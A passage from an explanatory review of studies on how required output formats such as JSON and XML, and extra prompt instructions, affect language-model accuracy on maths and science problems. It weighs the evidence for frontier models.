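Fan also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems from 2020 to 2024. It solved 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems. Opus solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). With extended thinking, the gap shrank to 2.3 points. On graduate-level science questions, the loss was 4.0 points, which was also not significant.

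Pooling the two sets gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the data. Fan reports no long prose prompt for Opus, so even if the loss is real, the extra instructions may have caused it rather than the JSON. Sonnet's results are also less stable than they appear in the table. Sonnet scored 93% with the long form in one set of runs, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service.

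### Instructions that the model already followed

Extra instructions can make a model worse at solving problems even when they only ask for what it already does. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved, described five features of each successful answer, such as its length, style or method, and added them to the prompt as instructions. The model had already met these requirements without being asked, so they shouldn't have made the problems harder.

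In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The added instructions told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write at least 18 sentences, use headings and avoid the word "metal", among other things. Claude correctly found 40, 36 and 46 but gave their sum as 86 instead of 122, apparently leaving out Monic's 36. It then added a section headed "Verification", where it checked the three numbers but not the sum.

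Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems it had solved before, and 85.0% of the questions that required combining facts from several sources. The 20 other models still solved between 65.3% and 97.8% of the maths problems they had solved before.

These figures overstate the interference, because a model can fail on a second attempt for other reasons. For six models, Qi and colleagues reworded the maths problems to match the length of the versions with instructions, but added no requirements. The models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with the instructions. The instructions therefore account for a loss of about 3 to 8 percentage points. There was no such control for Claude, whose 3.3% loss in maths is no larger than the loss that rewording alone caused in some of the other models.

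Attention to the added instructions was higher in failed replies than in successful ones, especially towards the end. This fits the earlier finding that boosting attention to an instruction can make a model neglect the question, but it doesn't prove that attention caused the failures. All the added requirements were written instructions, so the study supports the view that a request can do harm even without a decoding mask.

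### What applies to current frontier models

Opus 4.7 is the strongest model in these studies, and stronger ones have appeared since. The large accuracy losses occurred in small open models and older commercial ones, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. Lee and colleagues found no average loss from requested formats in three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The Opus 4.7 result is a reason to test long forms on hard problems, but it is too uncertain to establish that frontier models still lose accuracy.

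The effect of enforcement on frontier models is less clear, because Fan didn't use constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues tested smaller commercial models and found that enforced JSON did not harm their maths scores, but enforced XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's score by 59.4 points. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. The older GPT-5 nano did better with one of the same XML prompts, scoring 86.7% compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model mainly for enforced JSON.

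The advice to reason before answering applies to any model that writes from left to right, because such a model can use only what it has already written. It matters less for models that think before the visible reply, since they have done most of the working before the first field begins. Restricting the answer to a known range should also remain safe, but it helps little if the model rarely writes an impossible answer.
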